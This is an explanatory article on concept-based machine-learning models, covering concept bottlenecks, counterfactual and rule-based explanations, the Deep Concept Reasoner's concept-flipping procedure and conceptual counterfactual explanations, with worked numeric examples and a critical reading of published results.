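# Counterfactual and global explanations from concept-based models: what they tell a user about a model's decisions

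## What is a concept-based model, and what can it explain?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first detects properties of the input that a person can name and check, such as "yellow" in a photograph of fruit or "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. It then predicts a class from those properties, which researchers call concepts. A radiologist who disagrees with the model's grade for an X-ray can inspect the short list of medical findings used to predict it, whereas an ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from pixels and provides no such list.

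Such a list makes two kinds of explanation possible. A counterfactual explanation states which concepts would have had to be different for the model to change a particular decision. For example, if the joint space had not been narrow, the model would have given a lower grade. A global rule describes how the model decides in general, for example that it classifies anything yellow and not round as a banana.

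By 2009, engineers had built face and animal recognition systems on human-chosen attributes, but neural networks trained straight from input to output soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to this approach with modern networks and gave its standard form a name, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 CBM papers, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images.

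### From input to concepts, from concepts to class

The input x might be the pixel values of a photograph. The concept encoder g maps x to a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the task predictor f maps that list to a class, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is f(g(x)). In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concept values are called a bottleneck because the task predictor receives only them. Two photographs that produce the same concept values therefore get the same class, even if they differ in other ways.

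*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example with three concepts ("soft", "round", "yellow") and the class "banana". For a photograph of a ripe banana, g outputs soft = 1, round = 0, yellow = 1. The task predictor then applies the definition that a banana is yellow and not round. The definition omits softness because bananas can be soft or hard.

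In practice, g is usually a large neural network that people can't interpret, while designers keep f small. Most often f is a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results. A user can therefore follow the decision only from the concepts onward.

Koh and colleagues built one model for knee X-rays and another for birds. The X-ray model predicts ten clinical findings, among them joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification, and from these a grade of osteoarthritis. The bird model predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and from these one of 200 species. Every training example needs three parts: the image, its concept labels and its class. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train on them:

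- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, g learns to predict those labels, and the two halves meet only afterwards.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, errors included.
- In joint training, both learn at once, and a setting λ fixes how heavily concept errors count against class errors.

Once training ends, the model needs only the image.

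### Truth values, truth degrees and embeddings

The simplest way to represent a concept is as a truth value, either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Most encoders instead output a truth degree between 0 and 1. A degree near 1 indicates that the concept is present, and a degree near 0 that it is absent. Values in between can express uncertainty or partial presence. The degree is usually computed by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to the network's raw score s. A cut-off at 0.5 converts the degree to a truth value.

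One number per concept leaves little room for anything that the list of concepts omits. A ripe yellow plum and a ripe yellow peach are both soft, round and yellow, and a task predictor that receives only those three truth values cannot tell them apart. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues widen the channel. They represent each concept by a concept embedding, a vector of m numbers. For every input the network computes two vectors per concept: c⁺, which stands for the concept being present, and c⁻, which stands for its being absent. A scoring function takes both and returns the truth degree p, and the task predictor then receives the mixture

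p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

With k concepts, f now works on k × m numbers instead of k. The vector for "yellow" could encode the shade of yellow or the texture of the skin as well as whether the fruit is yellow, which would help f tell plums from peaches. This extra information is why embeddings raise accuracy, especially when the concept list is incomplete.

The gain has a price in readability. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of an embedding for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5. None of these entries has a meaning that a person could look up. The truth degree beside the vector stays readable, but the classification runs on the vector. (Information about the class that passes through concept scores or embeddings beyond what the concept names say goes by the name of leakage.)

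### Where the concepts come from

A concept-based model requires someone or something to choose and define its concepts, which Knab and colleagues call semantics, and then to connect each concept to patterns in the input, which they call grounding. Sources of concepts differ in who or what does each job.

With human labels, people do both. Radiologists assessed the findings in the knee X-rays. For the birds, Koh and colleagues smoothed noisy annotations by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This labelling is slow and expensive, and for many tasks no labelled data exist.

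Concepts and their labels can also come from two pretrained models. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and anything too close to a class name, since the concept "lemon" would explain nothing about the class "lemon". To label the images, they used CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text fits an image. The encoder learns to make each concept's activation follow CLIP's scores across the training images, so no one has to label the concepts by hand. The label-free experiments in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also take their concept labels from CLIP.

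Both routes start from words, but one can also start from a network that already does the task and look for regularities inside it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, fed each segment through a trained network, and grouped the segments with similar internal activations. Each group is a candidate concept. For police vans, one group contains wheels and another contains the police logo. They want the examples of a concept to make sense on their own, resemble one another, and matter for the prediction. *GCExplainer* (2021) applies the same kind of clustering to networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds.

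More recent work replaces the clusters with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) show a multimodal language model ten images that strongly activate a direction and ten that do not, and ask it to name the direction. The language model then labels the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and they train a new CBM on those labels. They add this labelling step because the name is only a hypothesis about what the direction responds to. *AnyBottle* (2026) also starts with a pool of discovered concepts, but adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, each time choosing the concept that best accounts for the model's current failures.

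### Changing a concept by hand

Suppose the X-ray model predicts a bone spur, but the radiologist can see that it is an artefact of the image. She changes that value to "absent", and the task predictor recomputes the grade. This is a concept intervention, and it changes a number inside the model, not anything in the patient's knee. The user replaces the predicted value ĉⱼ of concept j with her own value cⱼ and leaves the other concepts unchanged. Then f runs again on the edited list, but the encoder does not.

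How a user edits a concept depends on how the model represents it. In some of the bird models, f takes raw scores from before the sigmoid, so a score of 1 does not mean "true". Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "true" and to the 5th percentile for "false". They also edit related attributes together, because a red wing is usually not black as well. In an embedding model, the user sets the truth degree p to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixed vector with c⁺ or c⁻.

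An intervention can correct a mistake, as here. It can also serve as an experiment, in which the radiologist knows the spur is real but wants to see what the model would have predicted without it.

### What, how, and why not

That experiment answers one of three questions that Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep apart. They work through a knee X-ray with two concepts and two possible grades:

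| Question | Narrow joint space | Bone spurs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the grade? | present | present | 2 |
| How would the absence of bone spurs affect it? | present | absent (user's choice) | 2 |
| Why is it not grade 1? | absent (the answer) | present | 1 (user's choice) |

For "what?" the user supplies an image and reads off the concepts and class. For "how?" the user changes a concept and reads off the resulting class. Here, removing the spurs doesn't change the class. For "why not?" the user names a class, and the answer is a set of concept values that would have produced it, in this case a joint space that is not narrow.

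A user can answer "what?" and "how?" with a standard CBM alone. In the two-concept example, the user could also answer "why not?" by trying the other three combinations of concepts. The bird model's 112 attributes allow 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³, so an automatic method has to choose which concepts to flip.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers a "why not?" question. The term comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a proposal about automated decisions such as loans. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of the variables that led to the model's output, and other values of those variables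 that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues describe this with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the output is different.

They turn the definition into a search. Let m be the whole model, x the actual input and y′ the output that the user wants. The search looks for an x′ that keeps the following sum small:

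λ · (m(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the output is from the wanted output, y′, and d measures how far x′ has moved from x. The procedure solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all variables, each divided by that variable's typical spread in the data. A change then counts for less in a variable that varies widely, and minimising the sum tends to give solutions that change only a few variables.

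A counterfactual for a loan application with a handful of entries reads like advice. Counterfactuals for images are harder to interpret because the variables are pixels. The smallest change that gives an image a new class is often barely visible. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations, which can fool classifiers, and Wachter and colleagues point out that they are counterfactuals. Other methods produce visible changes but scatter them over thousands of pixels. In either case, the user has to work out what the changes mean from pixels that have no meaning individually.

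A concept-based model lets us search for a counterfactual over the predicted concepts ĉ instead of the input x. The definition of a counterfactual stays the same, but each variable now has a name, so the change can be described in a sentence. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give an example from bird identification. If the size of a black bird with a black beak changes from medium to large and all other concepts stay constant, the class may change from "crow" to "raven".

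### Local and global explanations, and how to read a rule

The crow and loan examples are both local explanations, which account for a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on all inputs, or on everything it assigns to a class. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) write that an explanation of how concepts relate to a class can either measure each concept's importance or give a logical rule. As an example of the first form, Oikarinen and colleagues draw the weights that lead from concepts to "orange" and "lemon" side by side, so that a reader can see what separates the two classes.

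Rules consist of literals. A literal is a concept or its negation, such as "yellow" or "not round", and the connectives AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬) join literals into longer statements. The toy definition from earlier reads

banana ⇔ ¬round ∧ yellow

where ⇔ means "exactly when". "Soft" does not appear, which tells the reader that softness makes no difference. Now suppose the class also has to cover unripe bananas, which are hard and green. An OR takes care of them:

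banana ⇔ (¬round ∧ yellow) ∨ (¬round ∧ ¬yellow ∧ ¬soft)

Anyone can evaluate this formula by hand when the truth values are 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic extends the connectives to degrees in between. NOT x becomes 1 − x. One common version uses the smaller of two degrees for AND and the larger for OR; another multiplies them for AND and uses x + y − xy for OR. Suppose a fruit has soft = 0.7, round = 0.2 and yellow = 0.9. Under the smaller-or-larger version, the first bracket is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. The second is the smallest of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.1. OR takes the larger of the two results, so "banana" holds to degree 0.8.

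The model made this prediction because the fruit satisfies the first bracket, so "yellow and not round" is by itself a local explanation. The whole line, including the bracket for unripe fruit, is the global explanation.

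## How does flipping concepts produce a counterfactual explanation?

The toy rule classifies a fruit as a banana if it is yellow and not round. To find a change that would have altered the decision, one can set "yellow" to false and evaluate the rule again. Barbiero and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for their model, the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR).

DCR is designed to combine the accuracy of concept embeddings with the readability of truth degrees. Its neural networks use the embeddings only to build a rule for each input. DCR then evaluates that rule on the truth degrees to get the class score.

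### Building a rule for one input

For each class, DCR has two small neural networks. Both take the embedding of one concept and return a number between 0 and 1.

The role network, φ, determines whether each concept appears plain or negated in the rule. For "banana", a role of 1 for "yellow" adds "yellow" to the rule, and a role of 0 for "round" adds "not round". The relevance network, ψ, determines how much each concept matters, and a concept with relevance near 0 drops out of the rule. DCR joins the remaining literals with AND.

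The embedding of "yellow" differs from one photograph to the next, so two fruits can get different rules for the same class. The rule for a ripe banana might contain "yellow", while the rule for an unripe one contains "not yellow". (DCR can also join the rules from many inputs into a summary of the class.)

Short rules are easier to read, so Barbiero and colleagues make the concepts compete for relevance. The relevance network first gives each concept a raw score. The softmax function converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and γᵢ is the logarithm of concept i's share. The relevance is then

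ψᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ · average of all γ)

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a setting. With τ = 1, a concept with an average γ gets a relevance of exactly 0.5, so a concept has to beat the average to count as relevant. All the γ values are negative, so a larger τ raises every relevance and makes the rules longer.

### Evaluating the rule

In their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues evaluate the rules with Gödel logic, the smaller-or-larger version of fuzzy logic. Let c be a concept's truth degree. The truth degree of its literal is

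ℓ = min( max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ) )

With a role of 1 this gives c, and with a role of 0 it gives 1 − c, the degree to which the concept is absent. Next, DCR takes relevance into account:

ℓ′ = max(1 − ψ, ℓ)

The class score is the smallest ℓ′ of all concepts. For a concept with relevance 1, ℓ′ is the truth degree of its literal. A concept with relevance 0 can't lower the score, because its ℓ′ is always 1.

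Suppose the encoder gives a fruit the truth degrees soft = 0.8, round = 0.1 and yellow = 0.9, and the two networks for "banana" return the roles and relevances in this table:

| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Literal | ℓ | Relevance | ℓ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.8 | 0 | not soft | 0.2 | 0.1 | max(0.9, 0.2) = 0.9 |
| round | 0.1 | 0 | not round | 0.9 | 0.9 | max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9 |
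| yellow | 0.9 | 1 | yellow | 0.9 | 0.95 | max(0.05, 0.9) = 0.9 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.9, so "banana" scores 0.9. The fruit is soft, so the literal "not soft" is mostly false, but this has little effect on the score because softness has a relevance of only 0.1. A single concept with relevance ψ can't pull the score below 1 − ψ. This floor is 0.9 for softness and 0.05 for yellowness.

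### Flipping concepts in order of relevance

To find a counterfactual, Barbiero and colleagues rank the concepts in the rule by relevance. They invert the truth degree of the most relevant concept, replacing c with 1 − c, and check whether the model's prediction changes. If it doesn't, they also invert the next concept, and so on until it does.

In the example, "yellow" is the first concept to flip. Its truth degree goes from 0.9 to 0.1, its ℓ′ becomes max(0.05, 0.1) = 0.1, and the score for "banana" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. One flip is enough, so the explanation is that if the fruit had not been yellow, the model would not have classified it as a banana.

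Flipping "round" instead would have worked equally well. Its truth degree would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, that of "not round" would fall to 0.1, and the score would again be 0.1. The procedure returns "yellow" because 0.95 is slightly more than 0.9, so the user never learns of the alternative. Flipping only "soft" would leave the score at 0.9.

The calculation also doesn't show which class replaces "banana". DCR has separate roles and relevances for every class, and the numbers above are only for "banana". With "yellow" at 0.1, the highest-scoring class might be "avocado" or "kiwi", and someone would have to evaluate the rules for those classes to find out. DCR's procedure produces untargeted counterfactuals, which only have to change the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes these from targeted counterfactuals, which have to reach a particular class, and notes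 that a targeted one may be more useful.

A rule can guide the search if it is sufficient for a prediction, meaning that the model makes that prediction whenever the rule holds. Changing only concepts outside the rule leaves the rule true and the prediction the same, so every counterfactual must alter at least one concept in the rule. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) states this as a duality theorem and uses it in the other direction, to build rules with the help of a counterfactual search. In the fruit example, any counterfactual has to flip "yellow" or "round". But the theorem applies to a rule that stays in force after the flip, and it isn't clear that DCR's rules do.

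### Does DCR build a new rule after a flip?

DCR could handle a flip in two ways. It could change only the truth degree of "yellow" and re-evaluate the existing rule, as in the calculation above. Or it could change the truth degree before using it to mix the "present" and "absent" vectors, which would also change the embedding. The role and relevance networks would then receive a different embedding and might produce a different rule.

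Rebuilding the rule from the new embedding can change whether a flip counts as a counterfactual. Suppose the role network now returns 0 for "yellow" instead of 1, as it might for an unripe banana, and nothing else changes. The rule then contains "not yellow", which holds to degree 0.9 after the flip, so "banana" still scores 0.9 and the flip is not a counterfactual. Keeping the rule fixed shows which flips would invalidate the reasons given for this fruit, whereas rebuilding it shows what DCR would predict for a fruit with different concepts.

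The paper doesn't make clear which one Barbiero and colleagues used. They write that they invert truth values until the prediction changes and that "the new rule represents a counterfactual explanation". The "new rule" could be the old one with some literals inverted, or one that the networks produced anew. Their software library, PyTorch, Explain!, doesn't make this clear either. In its *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial*, the DCR layer takes embeddings and truth degrees as separate inputs, so a programmer could change either or both. The tutorial shows how to request a "local" or a "global" explanation but not a counterfactual, and the library's *User Guide* lists no function for one.

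Other methods make this choice explicit. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (Li, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) predicts heart failure from health records, using a few named concepts and a code for everything else about the patient. It changes a concept, holds the code fixed and recomputes the risk. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) changes the internal representation as well. For each concept, it trains a model of what the representation usually looks like for a given input when the concept is present and when it is absent. It then draws a new representation from that model with the concept's label flipped.

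### When ranking by size fails

Ranking by relevance suits a rule that joins its literals with AND. When the rule holds, all of its relevant literals are true, so flipping any of them can only count against the class, as long as the rule stays fixed. The order of the flips affects how soon the prediction changes.

Most concept-based models don't predict with such rules. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, describe the standard approach as a linear combination of concepts, and there the obvious counterpart of relevance is the size of a concept's weight. Ranking by that size can fail completely. Take a model with three concepts and the score

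3a + 2b + 0.5c − 1.5

It predicts the positive class when the score is above 0. For an input with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the score is 0.5, so the prediction is positive. Now flip the concepts in order of weight:

| Step | a | b | c | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| flip a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | positive |
| then flip b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | positive |
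| then flip c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | positive |
| flip only b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | negative |

The procedure runs out of concepts without finding a counterfactual, although flipping b alone would have produced one. Concept a has the largest weight, but it is absent from this input, so flipping it means adding it, which pushes the score further from the boundary. Since the procedure keeps every flip, the later ones can't offset the effect of adding a.

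Sometimes the procedure succeeds but returns more concepts than needed. With the score 3a + 2b + 1.9c − 3.1, the input (0, 1, 1) starts at 0.8, and flipping a, b and c in turn gives 3.8, 1.8 and −0.1. The explanation lists all three concepts, although flipping b alone would have been enough, giving −1.2.

For a linear model, the remedy is to rank concepts by how much flipping each one would lower the score. In the first example, flipping a adds 3, flipping b subtracts 2 and flipping c adds 0.5, so only b is worth trying. The effects of separate flips add up in a linear model, so taking the largest reductions first gives the smallest possible set of flips. In a model where concepts interact, the effect of one flip depends on the others, and a method may have to test combinations.

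*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes formal requirements for counterfactual explanation methods. One of them, Success, requires a method to return at least one explanation for every query. Flipping concepts by weight violates this requirement in the first example.

### How well DCR's rankings find counterfactuals

Barbiero and colleagues tested how fast a model's confidence in its original prediction falls as they flip more concepts, starting with the most relevant. They plotted confidence against the number of flips and measured the area under the curve. A small area means that confidence drops sharply within the first few flips.

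The experiments used four datasets. In XOR, the class is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. In Trigonometry, three concepts give the signs of three hidden numbers, and the class depends on whether the sum of two of those numbers is positive. In Vector, the class depends on whether two arrows point the same way, and the concepts only compare the arrows with fixed reference directions. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations, and its 30 concepts come from the clustering method GCExplainer.

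The comparison covers a decision tree, logistic regression (a linear model), a neural network called ReluNet, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. LIME, which estimates which features mattered for a single prediction, provided explanations for XGBoost.

| Method | XOR | Trigonometry | Vector | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.339 ± 0.468 | 0.395 ± 0.380 | 0.443 ± 0.442 | 0.185 ± 0.311 |
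| Logistic regression | 0.992 ± 0.015 | 0.451 ± 0.402 | 0.530 ± 0.391 | 0.347 ± 0.351 |
| ReluNet | 0.622 ± 0.476 | 0.469 ± 0.429 | 0.448 ± 0.457 | 0.279 ± 0.387 |
| LIME | 0.674 ± 0.462 | 0.424 ± 0.422 | 0.450 ± 0.438 | 0.249 ± 0.372 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 ± 0.460 | 0.739 ± 0.431 | 0.804 ± 0.426 | 0.924 ± 0.226 |
| DCR | 0.344 ± 0.505 | 0.255 ± 0.436 | 0.394 ± 0.489 | 0.705 ± 0.467 |

Barbiero and colleagues write that DCR has the lowest value on three of the four datasets, but their reported values show this on only two, Trigonometry and Vector. On XOR, the decision tree's value is slightly lower than DCR's, at 0.339 against 0.344.

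I would not read much into any of these small gaps, because the spreads are enormous.

Barbiero and colleagues describe their results as means with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. For DCR on XOR, that interval would run from −0.16 to 0.85, although an area can't be negative. DCR leads the tree by 0.049 on Vector, about a tenth of either method's spread.

DCR does badly on Mutagenicity, the only dataset of real measurements in the table. Its area is 0.705, nearly four times the decision tree's 0.185, and only XGBoost does worse. Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's confidence as "a bit higher" than that of the interpretable baselines, and attribute this to its rules giving equal relevance to a larger set of concepts. The rules contain 13.6 concepts on average, compared with 4.8 for a decision tree trained on the truth degrees. Under Gödel logic, a concept with relevance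 0.6 can't lower the score below 0.4, so flipping concepts of middling relevance has a limited effect.

Flipping several concepts in such a test can also create a combination that never occurred in training, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists a variant that reduces this effect by dividing the drop in performance by the amount of change in the input.

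Barbiero and colleagues also print a second table, which shows some of the counterfactuals DCR found. Only this table includes CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes. The concepts are numbered f0, f1 and f2.

| Dataset | Original concepts | Class | Concepts after flipping | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | not f0, not f1 | 0 | not f0, f1 | 1 |
| XOR | f0, not f1 | 1 | not f0, not f1 | 0 |
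| Trigonometry | not f0, not f1, not f2 | 0 | not f0, f1, f2 | 1 |
| Trigonometry | f0, f1, not f2 | 1 | not f0, not f1, not f2 | 0 |
| Vector | f0, not f1 | 0 | not f0, f1 | 1 |
| Vector | not f0, not f1 | 1 | f0, f1 | 0 |
| CelebA | not f0, not f1, not f2 | 0 | f0, f1, f2 | 4 |

The XOR examples need only one flip, the fewest possible, because changing either input always changes the answer in XOR. The other examples need two or three. If the rule stayed fixed, flipping one highly relevant concept would be enough to break the old class's rule. The additional flips may have made another class's rule hold, or DCR may have built new rules as the concepts changed.

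The CelebA example is stranger because DCR's rules for that dataset contain one concept on average, with no variation, yet the counterfactual flips three. Two of them apparently lay outside the rule that was supposed to guide the search. Because the counterfactual flips every available concept, the user learns little about which one mattered.

### Conceptual counterfactuals for an ordinary network

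DCR needs a model built around concepts. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) applies the same kind of explanation to an ordinary image classifier, without retraining it or using its training data. The method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), takes an image that the classifier got wrong and searches for concepts whose addition or removal would have led to the correct class.

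In one example, a network classifies a photograph of a zebra as an African crocodile with 78% confidence. CCE scores the concept "field" at 0.43 and "water" at −0.79. The positive score means that adding "field" would make the network more likely to predict "zebra", and the negative score means that removing "water" would do the same. A developer might conclude that the network needs more training photographs of zebras in varied surroundings.

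An ordinary network has no value labelled "water" to flip, so Abid and colleagues first have to find a substitute. They split the network at a late layer. The lower part, b, turns an image x into a list of numbers called activations, and the upper part, t, turns the activations into class probabilities.

For each concept, they collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, then train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell the two groups apart from their activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the SVM's flat boundary between the groups. Moving an image's activations along the "stripes" vector should have roughly the effect of adding stripes to the image.

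The concept library for everyday photographs started with 170 concepts, including objects (mirror), settings (street), textures (metal) and image qualities (blurriness). The final library keeps the 168 whose SVMs were at least 70% accurate on images held back from training.

CCE then looks for a set of weights w, one for each concept, that makes this sum small:

loss( y, t( b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ ) ) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

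Here y is the correct class and cᵢ is the vector of concept i, scaled so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the examples. The loss is small when the network gives y a high probability. The other two terms penalise large weights. The penalty |w|₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to push most of them to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The search uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights together in many small steps. This avoids the trap in the linear example above, because each weight can move up or down, whichever helps.

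Without further limits, the search could recommend adding water to a photograph of a lake. Abid and colleagues therefore restrict the weights with "validity" constraints. A concept's weight can't be positive if the SVM already detects the concept in the image, and can't be negative if it doesn't. By "validity" they mean that a change is realistic. Elsewhere in this field, the word usually means that a counterfactual reaches the requested class, which Abid and colleagues call "correctness".

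The constraints also limit how much each concept can change. Suppose the snowiest example lies 4 units on the "snow" side of the boundary, and the image being explained lies 2 units on the other side. The weight for snow can then be at most (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5, which would make the image exactly as snowy as the snowiest example. After every step, the search moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit.

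### Recovering planted cues

To check whether CCE finds the real cause of a mistake, Abid and colleagues needed networks whose flaws they knew. They trained 20 networks to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, and planted a misleading cue in each. In one, every training photograph of a dog contained snow. That network later recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs without it.

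For each network, CCE was tested on 50 misclassified images without the cue. It ranked the cue among its top three concepts for 95% of the images on average, with the lowest rates for dogs on grass (70%) and dogs on sand (76%). Three concepts chosen at random would include the cue about 2% of the time.

A simpler version of CCE tries one concept at a time and ranks the concepts by how much each raises the probability of the correct class. It reached 91%, so most of the success comes from the concept vectors rather than the joint search. But in some cases the full version did much better. For dogs photographed with chairs, it found the cue in 98% of mistakes, compared with 36% for the simple version. An earlier method, CoCoX, reached 73%, but Abid and colleagues had to write their own version because its public repository lacked the algorithm.

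The most informative comparison is with a control network trained on the same animals without a planted cue. If CCE suggested "snow" for any dog without snow, it would do so for this network too. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, CCE never ranked the cue among its top three concepts for the control network. The exceptions were cats with cabinets (18%), dogs with horses (50%) and birds with water (66%). In the last two, a high score for the concept is weaker evidence that a network learned a planted cue.

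In real datasets, a cue rarely appears in every image of a class. When Abid and colleagues planted a cue in only some of the images, CCE still found it in most scenarios once the share reached about 20%. Results were less clear when the concept library lacked the cue. After they removed "snow" from the library, the top suggestions for the dog network were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. After they removed "bed", the list began with sofa, dog and bedclothes. Abid and colleagues say that such lists give a hint of the missing concept, which seems fair for the bed but overstated for the snow.

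They also tried CCE on medical images. A network for classifying skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin tones and only 24 on the darkest. For 23 of the 24 test images of dark skin it got wrong, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. In another test, a network for detecting collapsed lungs was trained only on X-rays taken from the front. For all 150 mistakes on X-rays taken from the side, "lateral view" had the most negative score.

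These results are encouraging, but Abid and colleagues already suspected both causes and had added the matching concepts to the library. CCE also sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for pictures of skin. The researchers think the vectors for these concepts may resemble skin textures that the library has no concept for, and that users can easily discard such suggestions. But a misleading suggestion that sounds medical would be harder to spot.

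### What else moves along a concept vector

CCE assumes that the same direction both detects a concept and adds it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, argue that these are two different directions. The decoding direction is used to detect whether a concept is present, and the encoding direction is the one along which the network's activations change when there is more of the concept.

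The direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose a network has two activations. More snow adds (1, 0) to them, and brighter light adds (1, 1). A snow detector that ignores brightness has to subtract the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Moving an image's activations one step in that direction adds two units of snow and removes one unit of brightness, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1). If the prediction changes, the cause could be the added snow or the dimmer light.

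An SVM's concept vector is a decoding direction. To measure how a prediction responds to a concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues follow earlier work and move along the encoding direction instead. They estimate this direction from how the activations vary together with the detector's output. The results with planted cues suggest that SVM vectors are usually good enough to pick out the right concept, but give less reason to trust the exact scores, such as 0.43 for "field".

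CCE also never produces an altered picture, so a user can't see what "less water" would look like. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) generates one. It puts a concept bottleneck inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so that concepts steer the edit, and it confines changes to the most relevant regions. However, the classifier is part of the generator, so the method doesn't directly explain a separate network that someone already uses. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (2026) edits a property in the input image and runs the whole existing network on the new picture.

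Another approach lists all the minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, instead of giving a single weighted answer. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for these sets by erasing concepts from a network's activations. A set is minimal if erasing only part of it would not change the prediction. For some correctly classified photographs of ships, one such set consists of "bay" and "countryside". A method that tests concepts one at a time would miss this set, because erasing either concept alone does not change the prediction.

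The number of possible sets doubles with every added concept, and a strict check of even one set can require many runs of the network. Canizales and colleagues reduce each check to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network's output away from its original prediction. Their experiments support this assumption but do not prove it. They also note that erasing one concept can change the strength of others.

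## Which of the many possible counterfactuals does the user get?

Suppose a model grades knee X-rays as "severe" or "mild" from three concepts: narrow joint space (a), bone spurs (b) and calcification (c). It predicts "severe" when the score

2a + 2b + c − 2.5

is above 0. One X-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs but no calcification:

| Change | a | b | c | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
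| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | severe |
| remove the narrow joint space | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | mild |
| remove the bone spurs | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | mild |
| add calcification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | severe |

Removing either finding alone brings the score to −0.5 and changes the grade. So "severe because of the narrow joint space" and "severe because of the bone spurs" are equally good explanations, but both are incomplete. Without calcification, the model predicts "severe" only when it detects both findings. A radiologist who sees just one of these explanations may conclude that the other finding made no difference.

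The full answer joins the two with OR: the grade would have been "mild" if the joint space had been normal or if there had been no bone spurs. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* defines the complete "closest possible world" explanation as an OR over every counterfactual at the smallest possible distance. Finding every smallest set of changes and every new value that works takes a lot of computation, and may be impossible when a feature can take infinitely many values. Most methods therefore return only one or a few counterfactuals, and their designers have to decide what makes one better than another.

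### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual

Dominici and colleagues compare methods on these measures, among others:

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | share of counterfactuals for which the model predicts the requested class | 96 of 100 succeed: 96% |
| Sparsity | number of concepts changed | removing only the bone spurs: 1 |
| Proximity to training data | distance between the counterfactual and the training examples | a combination that occurs in training: 0 |
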